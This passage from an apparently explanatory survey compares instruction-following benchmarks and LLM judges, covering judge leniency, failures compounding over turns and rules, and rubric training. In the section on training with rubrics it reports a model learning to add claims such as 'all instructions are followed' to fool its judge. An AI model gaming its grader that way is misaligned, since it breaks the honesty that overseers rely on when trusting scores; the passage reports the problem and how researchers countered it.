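| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Always yes | about 0.85 | 0 |

Good and bad judges differ mostly in the last column. Even fresh human readers reached only 0.744 there, so part of the difficulty is in the task.

A judge model's leniency is easiest to show with countable rules, because a program can check them exactly. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) used both GPT-4o and a program to score the same replies to prompts with ten such rules. GPT-4o passed 65.7% of the replies, while the program passed 21.3%. A judge that reads a reply without counting can easily accept 108 words as "under 100". The same leniency may have inflated FollowBench's format scores, since most of its format requests are open-ended questions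 that went to the judge.

Judges can also be too strict. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) had models write some replies that followed a constraint and others that deliberately broke it. The judge they chose, gpt-oss-120b, recognised 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the correct replies. Deliberate violations are usually blatant, whereas an assistant that is trying to comply might use one slang word in an otherwise formal letter. Failures of this subtler kind are the ones that matter for a style setting, and IF-RewardBench and RubricEval, which use ordinary replies, are better guides to how well judges catch them.

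### Errors on tone and errors on format

Pan and colleagues break down the accuracy of four judges by the type of criterion:

| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| Role or persona | 72.0% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Format and structure | 66.8% | 84.9% | 75.9% | 86.1% |
| Quantity limits | 68.7% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 86.6% |
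| All criteria | 71.2% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 86.2% |

GPT-4o did noticeably better on tone than on format, while o3-mini did the opposite. Personas were hard for all four models. One criterion asks whether a reply sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, and it's hard to specify the difference between shy and painfully shy.

IF-RewardBench suggests the opposite about tone. Its judges generally did best on numerical and format constraints and struggled with style and situation, a category that includes personas. They also fell furthest behind human readers on those two.

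How Pan and colleagues chose their cases probably explains much of the conflict. They removed every criterion on which four judges agreed, which would include most of the easy format checks, such as whether a reply contains a table, and leave the harder ones. Their answers for tone also came from agreement among models, so if those models all misjudge what counts as "friendly" in the same way, a judge that makes the same mistake is marked correct. Wen and colleagues' finding that judges are less reliable on style than on ordinary format rules is more convincing because they used human verdicts for tone.

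### Judging replies to system prompts

Judges have particular trouble with system prompts when they have no checklist. With a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro detected violations almost as well in conversations with a system prompt (an F1 score of 0.662) as in single requests without one (0.693). Wen and colleagues also had judges choose the better of two replies without a checklist, then turned these choices into rankings. They scored how well each ranking matched the human one from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (the same order), with 0 meaning no relation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.397 on single requests and 0.208 on those with a system prompt.

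The worst results came from about 50 instructions in which the system prompt and the user often ask for incompatible formats. In one, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks why Angiers is the best place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives the system prompt priority, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 preferred the reply that followed the user. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that the latest and most specific instruction should usually take priority. On this group of instructions, 14 of the 16 judges had negative scores, which means they tended to rank the replies backwards. An operator who used such a judge to compare two models could choose the one that drops the house style whenever a customer asks.

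RubricEval gave its judge models the exact criterion, but some still scored poorly. On Hard cases with system prompts, GPT-4o scored 49.5%, no better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.9%. Pan and colleagues note that a vague role, such as acting as a helpful assistant, is harder to verify than a requirement to use a specific data format.

### Noisy verdicts and stable rankings

Judges often disagree about individual replies but rank the assistants in almost the same order. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same replies to three judges, and an assistant's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of criteria, but about 90% of criteria passed whichever judge was scoring, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),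 was only 0.53 to 0.64. Even so, the judges' rankings of 14 models had correlations of at least 0.97.

Some simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Let p be the share of an assistant's replies that really meet a constraint. A judge passes a reply that meets it with probability a, and one that breaks it with probability b. The score it reports is

$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

Suppose one assistant is formal in 90% of its replies and another in 70%. A lenient judge that marks 97% of formal replies and 50% of informal replies as formal gives them scores of 92.3% and 82.9%. A strict judge that marks 85% of formal replies and 10% of informal replies as formal gives them 77.5% and 62.5%. Neither judge's scores match the true rates, but both put the first assistant ahead. This will happen whenever a judge is more likely to mark a formal reply as formal than an informal one, and has the same error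 rates for both assistants. Xu and colleagues note that some judges may favour their own writing, which can change the order as well as the scores.

A statement such as "this assistant keeps a formal tone 92% of the time" therefore means little unless readers know which judge scored the replies. Comparing two assistants with the same judge is safer. But a stable ranking doesn't help an operator catch individual replies that are too casual, because each alert depends on a single noisy verdict.

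Pan and colleagues found that judges agreed more when they considered one criterion at a time and gave their reasons first. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B score one small model's replies. When the judges went through the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, the small model's score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. When they answered a separate question for each criterion and gave reasons first, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. In a related test on part of RubricEval, the same change raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 63.4% to 82.2%.

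Asking about each criterion separately takes more requests to the judge and may not suit every model. Wen and colleagues put the whole checklist in one request, citing earlier work in which reasoning models did better that way. They also found that taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered the score to 0.284.

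### Dividing the work between programs and judges

Pan and colleagues suggest rule-based checks for format, and Xu and colleagues recommend programs for format and judges for matters such as tone or audience. Some constraints need both. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles of at most eight words each. Counting to eight is trivial for a program, but finding the titles in a free-form reply is not. A sensible division would be:

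| Instruction | Checker |
|---|---|
| Under 100 words, no bullet points, no emoji | A program |
| Ten titles of at most eight words each | A judge to find the titles, then a program to count the words |
| Every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold | A judge to find the adjectives, then a program to check for bold |
| Formal tone, or words a ten-year-old knows | A judge that gives reasons, with people checking a sample |
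| A persona, such as a shy child | Several judges or people, with a report of how often they disagree |

Programs that score responses need checking too. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests many instructions at once, describes an early audit that reversed 8.0% of its programs' verdicts by making the programs ignore cosmetic differences, such as which symbol marks a bullet point. A later comparison with about 500 human labels found complete agreement for 18 of 19 programs and 80% for the other, and exposed a bug. A program stays fixed once somebody corrects it, but a judge's errors can change with each new version of the model.

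### The requests that benchmarks leave out

Many benchmarks drop the constraints that are hardest to judge. IFEval excluded tone from the start. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* began with 24 instructions and excluded the two that needed a judge, one asking for an analogy and the other for a counterargument. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three judges gave the same verdict on at least 70% of replies. They give "Write a creative response" as an example of the kind of constraint this removes, but "All responses must be snarky" survived.

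Even the benchmarks that test judges leave out cases that raters disagree on. Pan and colleagues discarded the cases on which their last two models disagreed. When Wen and colleagues built their rankings, they kept only the 71.2% of reply pairs on which both human checkers agreed. They told checkers to remove, among others, pairs in which both replies broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. Such pairs are common when judging tone, since two replies can both be too stiff, one of them only slightly.

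This filtering is reasonable because a yes-or-no score for creativity has no correct value if readers can't agree on whether a reply is creative. But it makes both judges and assistants look more reliable than they are. Suppose a judge agrees with human readers 90% of the time on 60 plain style requests and 60% of the time on 40 vague ones. Agreement over all 100 requests is 78%, but it rises to 90% if the benchmark drops the vague ones.

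Vague requests such as "sound natural", "be warm but not gushing" and "write the way I do" are also among the most likely to appear in someone's custom instructions. Evaluators can instead keep them and report the disagreement, for example by stating what share of readers found a reply warm enough. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that judges may need a finer scale than yes or no for style and situation constraints.

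## How well do assistants follow instructions in the system prompt?

Most of the tests described so far put the constraints in the user's message, but two benchmarks directly test whether assistants follow the system prompt. SysBench (2024) scores every reply in a short conversation, so it can show where an assistant first breaks an instruction. AdvancedIF (2025) scores only the last reply of a longer conversation but sets many more constraints.

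### Five messages under one system prompt

For *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of system prompts from online logs and removed duplicates. Then 21 trained annotators chose 500 prompts and edited them so that each had a clear task and varied constraints. Each system prompt comes with five user messages, which GPT-4o helped draft and the annotators rewrote, so each tested model writes 2,500 replies.

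The constraints fall into six types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Refuse any question about religion |
| Content | End every reply with "Glad to help" |
| Background | Assume that people can travel between the stars |
| Role | Be a spy named Alex |
| Format | Keep every sentence to 20 words or fewer |
| Style | Answer in a formal and academic tone |

Some constraints apply to every reply, but many, such as an instruction to be gentle when the user seems upset, apply only in certain situations. The annotators therefore wrote a checklist for each user message that listed only the relevant constraints, 2.4 on average.

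One of the system prompts, originally in Chinese, sets up an adviser on government policy. The assistant must name a specific law or policy in every answer, introduce itself if the user says hello, and answer questions about intellectual property in English. The user says hello in the first message but doesn't ask about intellectual property until the fifth. By then the conversation has run for four turns in Chinese, and the assistant must apply the English rule for the first time. A typical style setting, such as a formal tone, is easier in this respect because it applies from the first reply onwards and each reply becomes an example for the next.

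About a fifth of the messages in SysBench ask for something that conflicts with the system prompt, and the assistant is then supposed to follow the system prompt. These conflicts explain little of the failure rate for the best models. GPT-4o met every constraint in 76.4% of all its replies and in 77.8% of its replies to messages without a conflict.

GPT-4o is also the judge. It reads the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new reply and the checklist, then gives its reasons and a yes or no for each item. Qin and colleagues report that its verdicts matched human ones more than 94% of the time. But it also judges countable rules, such as the 20-word limit, and Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o was far more lenient on such rules than a program was. SysBench's format scores may therefore be a little too high.

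### From single constraints to whole conversations

SysBench turns the verdicts into three scores. Suppose there are m conversations of n turns each, and c constraints apply at turn j of conversation i. Let s be 1 if the reply meets constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR), instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) and session stability rate (SSR) are

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_{ij}}\sum_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

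$$\text{ISR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{a}\prod_{k=1}^{c_{ij}} s_{ijk}$$

The CSR is a constraint-level pass rate that weights every reply equally, regardless of how many constraints it has. The ISR is the response-level pass rate. SysBench's SSR measures how much of a conversation passes, on average, before the first failure. It isn't comparable with FollowBench's SSR, which is a constraint-level pass rate. It is closer to FollowBench's consistent satisfaction levels, but uses turns instead of levels.

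Suppose an assistant must be formal, avoid bullet points and stay under 100 words, and it breaks one of these rules once in five replies. It has met 14 of 15 constraints, so its CSR is 93%. Four of its five replies are perfect, so its ISR is 80%. SSR counts only the perfect replies before the first slip, so it is 80% if the slip comes in the fifth reply, 40% if it comes in the third and 0% if it comes in the first.

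### Results from 2024

Qin and colleagues tested 16 models, all of them now obsolete. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | CSR | ISR | SSR | Format constraints met | Style constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 74.1% | 51.8% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.4% | 66.2% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 60.3% | 36.6% | 80.8% | 71.3% |
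| Qwen2-7B | 47.0% | 26.9% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o had the highest SSR, but it judged its own replies. Its SSR of 54.4% over five turns means it gave an average of 2.7 good replies before its first failure. GPT-4o looks much more dependable by its CSR than by its SSR, even though both are calculated from the same replies.

On SysBench, 12 of the 16 models did better on format than on style, three did better on style, and one tied. FollowBench found style easier, but the two benchmarks' instructions differ. FollowBench's hardest format requests combine five rules, so a model can fail in many ways. SysBench's format constraints include simple ones, such as using Markdown, the common markup for headings and lists, which many assistants use anyway. Some of its style constraints are conditional, so the assistant may have to notice that a user is upset before choosing the right tone.

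Role constraints were the easiest for most models. Even Qwen2-7B, the weakest model overall, met 81% of them. But the sample messages for this type are questions such as "What is your name?", so a high score may only show that an assistant can state its role, which is easier than keeping up a character's manner for a whole conversation.

### Compounding and drift

The SSR doesn't show whether a model gets worse at following the system prompt as a conversation goes on, which matters for style settings. Qin and colleagues report, for each model, the share of conversations with no mistakes in the first turn, in the first two turns, and so on up to five. In the 356 conversations where later messages build on earlier ones, GPT-4o's share fell from 84.8% after one turn to 33.7% after five. This drop alone doesn't show that GPT-4o gradually forgot the system prompt, because the share would also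 fall if the model were equally likely to make a mistake on every turn.

The share would fall even if GPT-4o forgot nothing, because a conversation that has slipped once can never become unbroken again. If q is the share of still-unbroken conversations that survive a given turn, the unbroken share R after n turns is

$$R_n = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

When every q has the same value p, this is simply p multiplied by itself n times. An assistant that follows a style setting in 95% of its replies, whatever the turn, will get through 20 turns without a slip in

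$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of conversations. To keep 90% of 20-turn conversations unbroken, it would have to follow the setting in about 99.5% of its replies. This is compounding, in which the record gets worse but the assistant doesn't. Drift is a fall in the chance itself, so that the twentieth reply is less likely to follow the setting than the first.

Starting a new conversation should help if an assistant drifts, but not if its slips merely add up over many replies, because in that case the thirtieth reply is as reliable as the second.

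The importance of following an instruction in every reply also depends on the purpose. One long reply in 20 is a small nuisance to someone who likes short answers, and the response-level pass rate describes their experience well. But if a product reads replies aloud, a single table could spoil the conversation.

Compounding also makes the SSR depend on how long the conversations are. The assistant with a steady 95% would have an SSR of 86% in five-turn conversations and 61% in 20-turn ones. SSRs from benchmarks with different conversation lengths therefore can't be compared.

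### Looking for drift in SysBench

Dividing each turn's unbroken share by the previous one gives the share of surviving conversations that each turn keeps. These are the figures for three models, again in the conversations where later messages build on earlier ones:

| Model | Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Still unbroken | 84.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% |
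| | Kept from the turn before | | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Still unbroken | 78.7% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 27.8% | 16.3% |
| | Kept from the turn before | | 74% | 72% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Still unbroken | 69.9% | 48.3% | 32.0% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| | Kept from the turn before | | 69% | 66% | 69% | 80% |

Of the conversations in which GPT-4o had not yet failed, between 78% and 82% survived each turn after the first. A constant 80% survival rate over those turns would have left 34.7% of conversations after five turns, which is almost exactly the actual figure, so the decline comes mostly from a roughly constant failure rate compounding over turns.

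At the second turn, Qwen2.5-72B followed its instructions in 74% of the conversations where it had not yet failed. By the fifth turn, that share had fallen to 59%. If it had stayed at 74%, about 23% of all conversations would have ended without a failure, instead of 16.3%. Compounding failures therefore explain most of this model's decline too, but not the last seven points.

Qwen's decline could be drift, or the later messages could be harder, for example because more constraints apply to them or because the right answer depends on details from earlier turns. Every model received the same messages, and neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3.1 70B shows a similar decline, so the later messages can't be much harder for every model, though they could be harder for Qwen. Chance also plays some part, since only 99 of Qwen's conversations were still unbroken before the last turn, which gives the 59% a margin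 of error of about ten points. Llama's apparent recovery at the fifth turn is based on only 79 conversations.

Models copying their own earlier mistakes cannot explain the 59%. The calculation excludes a conversation after its first mistake, so every reply counted in the 59% followed four correct ones. A model that has broken a rule may still copy its mistake in other cases, since Qin and colleagues found that replacing earlier replies with correct ones generally improved later replies.

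The calculation is biased because the surviving conversations tend to be the easy ones. Suppose half of all conversations have easy rules, which the assistant follows 95% of the time, and half have hard rules, which it follows 60% of the time. Even if neither rate changes as the conversation goes on, the share kept rises from 81% at the second turn to 90% at the fifth, because the hard conversations drop out sooner. So GPT-4o may be drifting a little, or the later messages may be slightly harder, even though its figures are flat. Whatever is causing Qwen's decline may also have a larger effect than the decline shows.

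A cleaner test would put the same request at different points in a conversation, whereas SysBench always presents its messages in the same order.

### Related and unrelated messages

In the other 144 conversations, the five messages are unrelated. This resembles everyday use of a style setting, where someone asks for a recipe and then for help with a spreadsheet.

In SysBench, GPT-4o's SSR was 48.9% for conversations with unrelated messages and 56.7% for those with related messages. Fourteen of the 16 models did worse when the messages were unrelated, and the other two did about equally well on both kinds. The 48.9% figure is the average of the results for the five turns. The published table incorrectly lists 54.4%, because its column for conversations with unrelated messages repeats the figures for the whole benchmark.

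All 16 models scored lower in the unrelated conversations than in the related ones at the first turn, before the subject could change, so we can't conclude from the gap that changing the subject weakens the system prompt's effect. GPT-4o met every constraint in 77.8% of first replies in the unrelated conversations and 84.8% in the related ones. The unrelated conversations also have slightly more constraints per message (2.52 against 2.33), so they were probably harder from the start.

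### AdvancedIF's longer rubrics

Models soon improved, and benchmarks became harder. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, contains 1,645 conversations, 507 of which test the system prompt. These 507 have about 11 turns and ten criteria each. The instructions cover length and formatting, tone, language and safety, and some describe a particular product, such as a voice assistant.

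Experts held the conversations with a language model and wrote the rubrics by hand, and other people reviewed the rubrics in several rounds. A judge model, o3-mini, checks the final reply in each conversation against each criterion. The score is the percentage of final replies that meet every criterion. It doesn't show whether the assistant failed to follow instructions earlier in the conversation, and it can't separate compounding from drift.

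He and colleagues tested most of the models twice, once with their normal reasoning before each answer and once with as little as possible. The results on the system-prompt conversations were:

| Model | Normal reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.8% | 52.9% |

Reasoning made almost no difference for three of the four models. It helped more on single requests with many constraints, where GPT-5 scored 86.9% with normal reasoning and 81.3% with minimal reasoning. With 507 conversations, each score in the table has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is probably real.

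GPT-5's 72.8% looks no better than the 76.4% that GPT-4o achieved on SysBench. But GPT-5 had to meet about four times as many constraints in each reply. If its failures were independent of one another, a score of 72.8% over 9.8 criteria would mean that it met

$$0.728^{1/9.8} \approx 97\%$$

of individual criteria, compared with GPT-4o's 87.1% on SysBench. The true figure is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same replies, but the comparison shows how misleading it is to set the two headline scores side by side.

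### Why AdvancedIF understates everyday reliability

He et al. deliberately made AdvancedIF difficult by keeping a prompt only if it had caused a model to break an instruction in the final turn. Scores on these prompts are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often an assistant will ignore its system prompt in ordinary use.

Suppose an older model fails in 100 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, and a newer model fails in 27 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. The newer model fails in 3.6% of ordinary conversations. On a benchmark made from the 100 conversations in which the older model failed, it fails 27% of the time, roughly GPT-5's failure rate on AdvancedIF. The counts in this example are invented. The real everyday failure rate could be higher or lower than 3.6%, and AdvancedIF results alone aren't enough to determine it.

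Errors by the judge may also lower the scores, since they compound over criteria. A judge that wrongly failed 2% of met criteria would pass only 82% of flawless replies with 9.8 criteria each. Errors in the other direction would raise the scores by passing replies that broke a rule. On a separate set of replies with human labels, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.723, which is consistent with many errors of both kinds.

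### Training on rubrics

He and colleagues also used rubrics to train a model. They trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to write rubrics and another to judge replies against them. They then used both copies in reinforcement learning to reward a third for replies that met every criterion. The third copy's score on the system-prompt conversations rose from 42.4% to 51.5%.

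Partial credit, which rewarded the share of criteria met, worked less well, with a score of only 46.5%. He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward makes the model attend to the whole rubric, and that partial credit may pass on more of the judge's mistakes. An all-or-nothing reward also suits style instructions, because a formal three-page reply doesn't meet a request for short, formal answers.

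In early runs, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge into passing them. He et al. then added two criteria to every rubric: the reply must be free of odd additions such as self-praise, and it must be complete. A program that counts words can't be misled this way, so judge-scored training adds this problem to those of checker-only training.

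### Scores from 2026

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a June report on the company's new reasoning model, describes similar training with a wider range of material. The practice conversations cover more than 40 subject areas and include instructions from the company that runs the platform, developers and users, which sometimes conflict. Programs check the constraints they can, a judge model checks the rest several times, and a reward model scores general quality. The quality score affects the reward only when all the replies in a group have followed the instructions equally well.

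Microsoft AI tested its model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three benchmarks of instruction following. MultiChallenge, the third in the table, is a test of long conversations:

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 69 | 50 |
| AdvancedIF | 85 | 86 |
| MultiChallenge | 53 | 57 |

Microsoft AI's AdvancedIF scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 72.8% because they cover the whole benchmark, including the conversations without a system prompt, and count individual criteria instead of whole replies. The benchmark averages between seven and eight criteria per conversation, so a model that met 86% of them would give a flawless reply only about a third of the time if failures were independent. But Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, gave flawless replies 63.8% of the time in He and colleagues' test of the whole benchmark. Either failures are concentrated in a few replies,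 or Microsoft AI's judge was stricter.

The comparison between the two models is more informative, because Microsoft AI tested both itself. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 19 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on IFBench, which uses artificial constraints, but the two were level on AdvancedIF. Human raters who compared the models' replies to 1,276 realistic tasks also found no clear difference in how well the models followed instructions, although they preferred MAI-Thinking-1's style and tone. The IFBench scores would have been little help to an operator choosing between these two models for a product with a detailed system prompt.

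## Does a rule that holds once hold every time, and alongside other rules?

Someone who writes a style rule in a settings box will make hundreds of different requests under it, usually alongside other rules. A benchmark that tests each rule once, in one wording, can't show whether the rule will still work under those conditions.

### Ten versions of the same request

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first took 48 IFEval prompts and varied only the word limit, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. The small open model Qwen3-8B was so sensitive to the number that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make it fail many prompts.

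They then built IFEval++, which adds nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Three variants of each prompt only reword it. Three add a compatible rule, such as a single blank line between paragraphs, but the checking program ignores the added rule. The last three change a detail of the original rule (around 450 words instead of at least 400), or apply the rule to a different task if it has no adjustable detail. A language model wrote the variants, and another compared them with the checking code to remove faulty ones.

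The benchmark's metric, reliable@k, gives credit for a prompt only if the model passes all k versions of it:

$$\text{reliable@}k = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k$$

Here s is 1 if the reply to that version meets every constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average over all prompts. Suppose two assistants each get four requests in four versions:

| Request | Versions assistant A passes | Versions assistant B passes |
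|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Email | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Summary | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Poem | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All versions | 75% | 75% |
| reliable@4 | 75% | 0% |

Assistant A's user can learn not to rely on the rule for poems, but assistant B's user never knows when it will fail.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. These are the results for the best commercial model, the best open one and the one with the largest drop:

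| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 that add a rule | With 3 that change the rule or task | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5's score falls by 18.3% from the first column to the last, and Qwen3-0.6B's falls by 61.8%. The last column requires a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt, so the 18.3% drop doesn't mean GPT-5 is 18.3% less likely to follow a single reworded prompt. A model that passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts. It failed about 22 of the 541 original prompts and at least one version of about 117. The ordinary IFEval score therefore counted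 about 95 prompts as successes even though GPT-5 failed at least one reworded version of each.

Rewording reduced compliance the least, so users don't need to find the perfect phrase. Instructions in a settings box keep the same wording while the requests change, so the variants with a new task match that situation most closely. However, the benchmark groups them with variants that change the rule.

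Dong and colleagues had two small models rate in advance how confident they were of following each prompt, and the ratings predicted success barely better than chance. Giving a model several attempts helped more. With three attempts per prompt and a program to pick out a response that passed, the small Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt. An operator could use this method for a word limit, which a program can check, but not for a friendly tone.

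### What multiplication predicts

Compounding applies to rules as it does to turns. If an assistant meets each of k rules with probability p, and its failures are independent, the chance that a reply meets them all is

$$R_k = p^k$$

At 95% per rule, that is 86% for three rules and 60% for ten.

The formula can be wrong in either direction. If rules interfere with one another, p falls as the user adds more, and the assistant follows all of them less often than the formula predicts. If failures cluster in the same replies, it follows all of them more often than predicted. In the extreme case, an assistant that ignores every rule in one reply out of 20 and follows them all in the rest is flawless 95% of the time, however many rules there are.

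### Testing the formula on ComplexIF

ComplexIF, the benchmark from Xu and colleagues, varies the number of constraints within realistic conversations. A language model strips the format requirements from an existing request, plans a conversation about the remaining topic, and adds one to three IFBench constraints to the user's messages. A strong model then plays the assistant and writes up to eight versions of the final reply. Xu and colleagues keep the task only if at least one version meets every constraint. Each tested model receives the finished conversation and writes only the last reply, which must meet all the constraints.

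This produced 1,245 tasks that programs can check. Averaged over 14 models, the results were:

| | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-level pass rate | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| Response-level pass rate | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Response-level rate if failures were independent | | about 17% | about 6% |

Adding constraints didn't make each one harder to meet, but replies that met all of them became much rarer. The last row shows what the formula predicts from each model's constraint-level rate for the same number of constraints. Models scored 3.0 points above that prediction with two constraints and 6.0 points above it with three. Xu and colleagues explain that some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet, so failures cluster in the same replies. Conversation length, between four and ten turns, made no detectable difference.

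Predictions based on the single-constraint rate of 33.4% would be only 11% and 4%, which would exaggerate the clustering. The constraints in the longer tasks were apparently a little easier, probably because the filter had removed combinations that the strong model couldn't satisfy. Removing them may also have hidden some interference between constraints.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks. Such low scores reflect the difficulty of IFBench's puzzles more than that of ordinary style rules. In one conversation, each sentence of a poem had to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", which failed the check.

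ComplexIF also has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF, with an average of 6.8 criteria each. The criteria cover things such as tone, persona and audience, and judge models score most of them. On these tasks, the 14 models met 90.6% of individual criteria, but their response-level pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. One system prompt described a playful social media adviser whose knowledge of trends ended in early 2023 and who had to admit this when asked about anything later. Asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the tone, hashtags and emoji but presented its advice as current. It met five of the six criteria, so the reply failed.

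One set uses IFBench's contrived constraints and the other uses requests closer to what people write, so the contrast between them isn't evidence that tone is easier than format. A model's rank can also differ between the sets. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the judge-scored tasks and third on the program-checked ones.

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the program-checked tasks from 22.3% to 37.6% and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. Average replies grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, including the reasoning. He et al. had found almost no benefit from reasoning for most models on AdvancedIF's system-prompt conversations. The difference makes sense if reasoning mainly lets a model draft, count and correct, which matters more for a word puzzle than for a persona.

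### Ten simple rules

Harada and colleagues gave older models the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten rules from IFEval. They chose only rules that don't conflict and used a program to check whether the models followed them.

| Model | Replies that meet 1 rule | Replies that meet all 5 | Replies that meet all 10 | Individual rules met, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
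| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% |

The last three models look equally good with one rule but very different with ten, so a test of single rules would not have shown the difference between them.

GPT-4o's success rate on each rule fell from 94% when the rule was tested alone to 85% when there were ten. If the rate had stayed at 94%, the model would have met all ten rules in 54% of replies (0.94^10). At 85%, the expected share is 20% (0.85^10), close to the 21% observed. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison across six models. Multiplying the success rates of rules tested alone missed the actual ten-rule score by 34 points on average, while multiplying the rates measured with all ten rules present missed it by only two.

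So for these rules, failures were nearly independent, and each rule was also harder to meet when combined with others. ComplexIF found that failures clustered and that individual constraints did not become harder to meet as more were added. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* supports Harada and colleagues' finding of independence. Across 14 models and up to 12 program-checked constraints, failures on different constraints had almost no correlation (0.017 on average), and models stopped performing reliably beyond five or six constraints.

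The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement. In one analysis of ComplexIF, 36% of the tasks were too hard for all 14 models while others were easy, and that variation alone makes failures cluster. Harada and colleagues used plain writing prompts and had excluded the rules with very low success rates. Everyday requests also vary considerably in difficulty, so some clustering is likely in ordinary use.

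Combining rules can sharply reduce compliance with one of them without affecting the others. Harada and colleagues also tested style rules for computer code, one of which limited each line to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. One of the other five required a standard licence notice, a long passage that breaks the limit if the model copies it without line breaks. This conflict between two seemingly unrelated rules may explain the drop, though Harada and colleagues don't identify a cause.

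Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that growing tension between rules was an important reason why performance falls as developers add more of them. Harada and colleagues screened out conflicting rules in advance, but few people do this with their own settings, which can easily include both "Keep it short" and "always explain your reasoning". Elder and colleagues tried to improve compliance by adding a step after the reply is written. This raised the share of instructions followed by up to seven percentage points with two instructions, but only up to four with ten.

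### From dozens of rules to thousands

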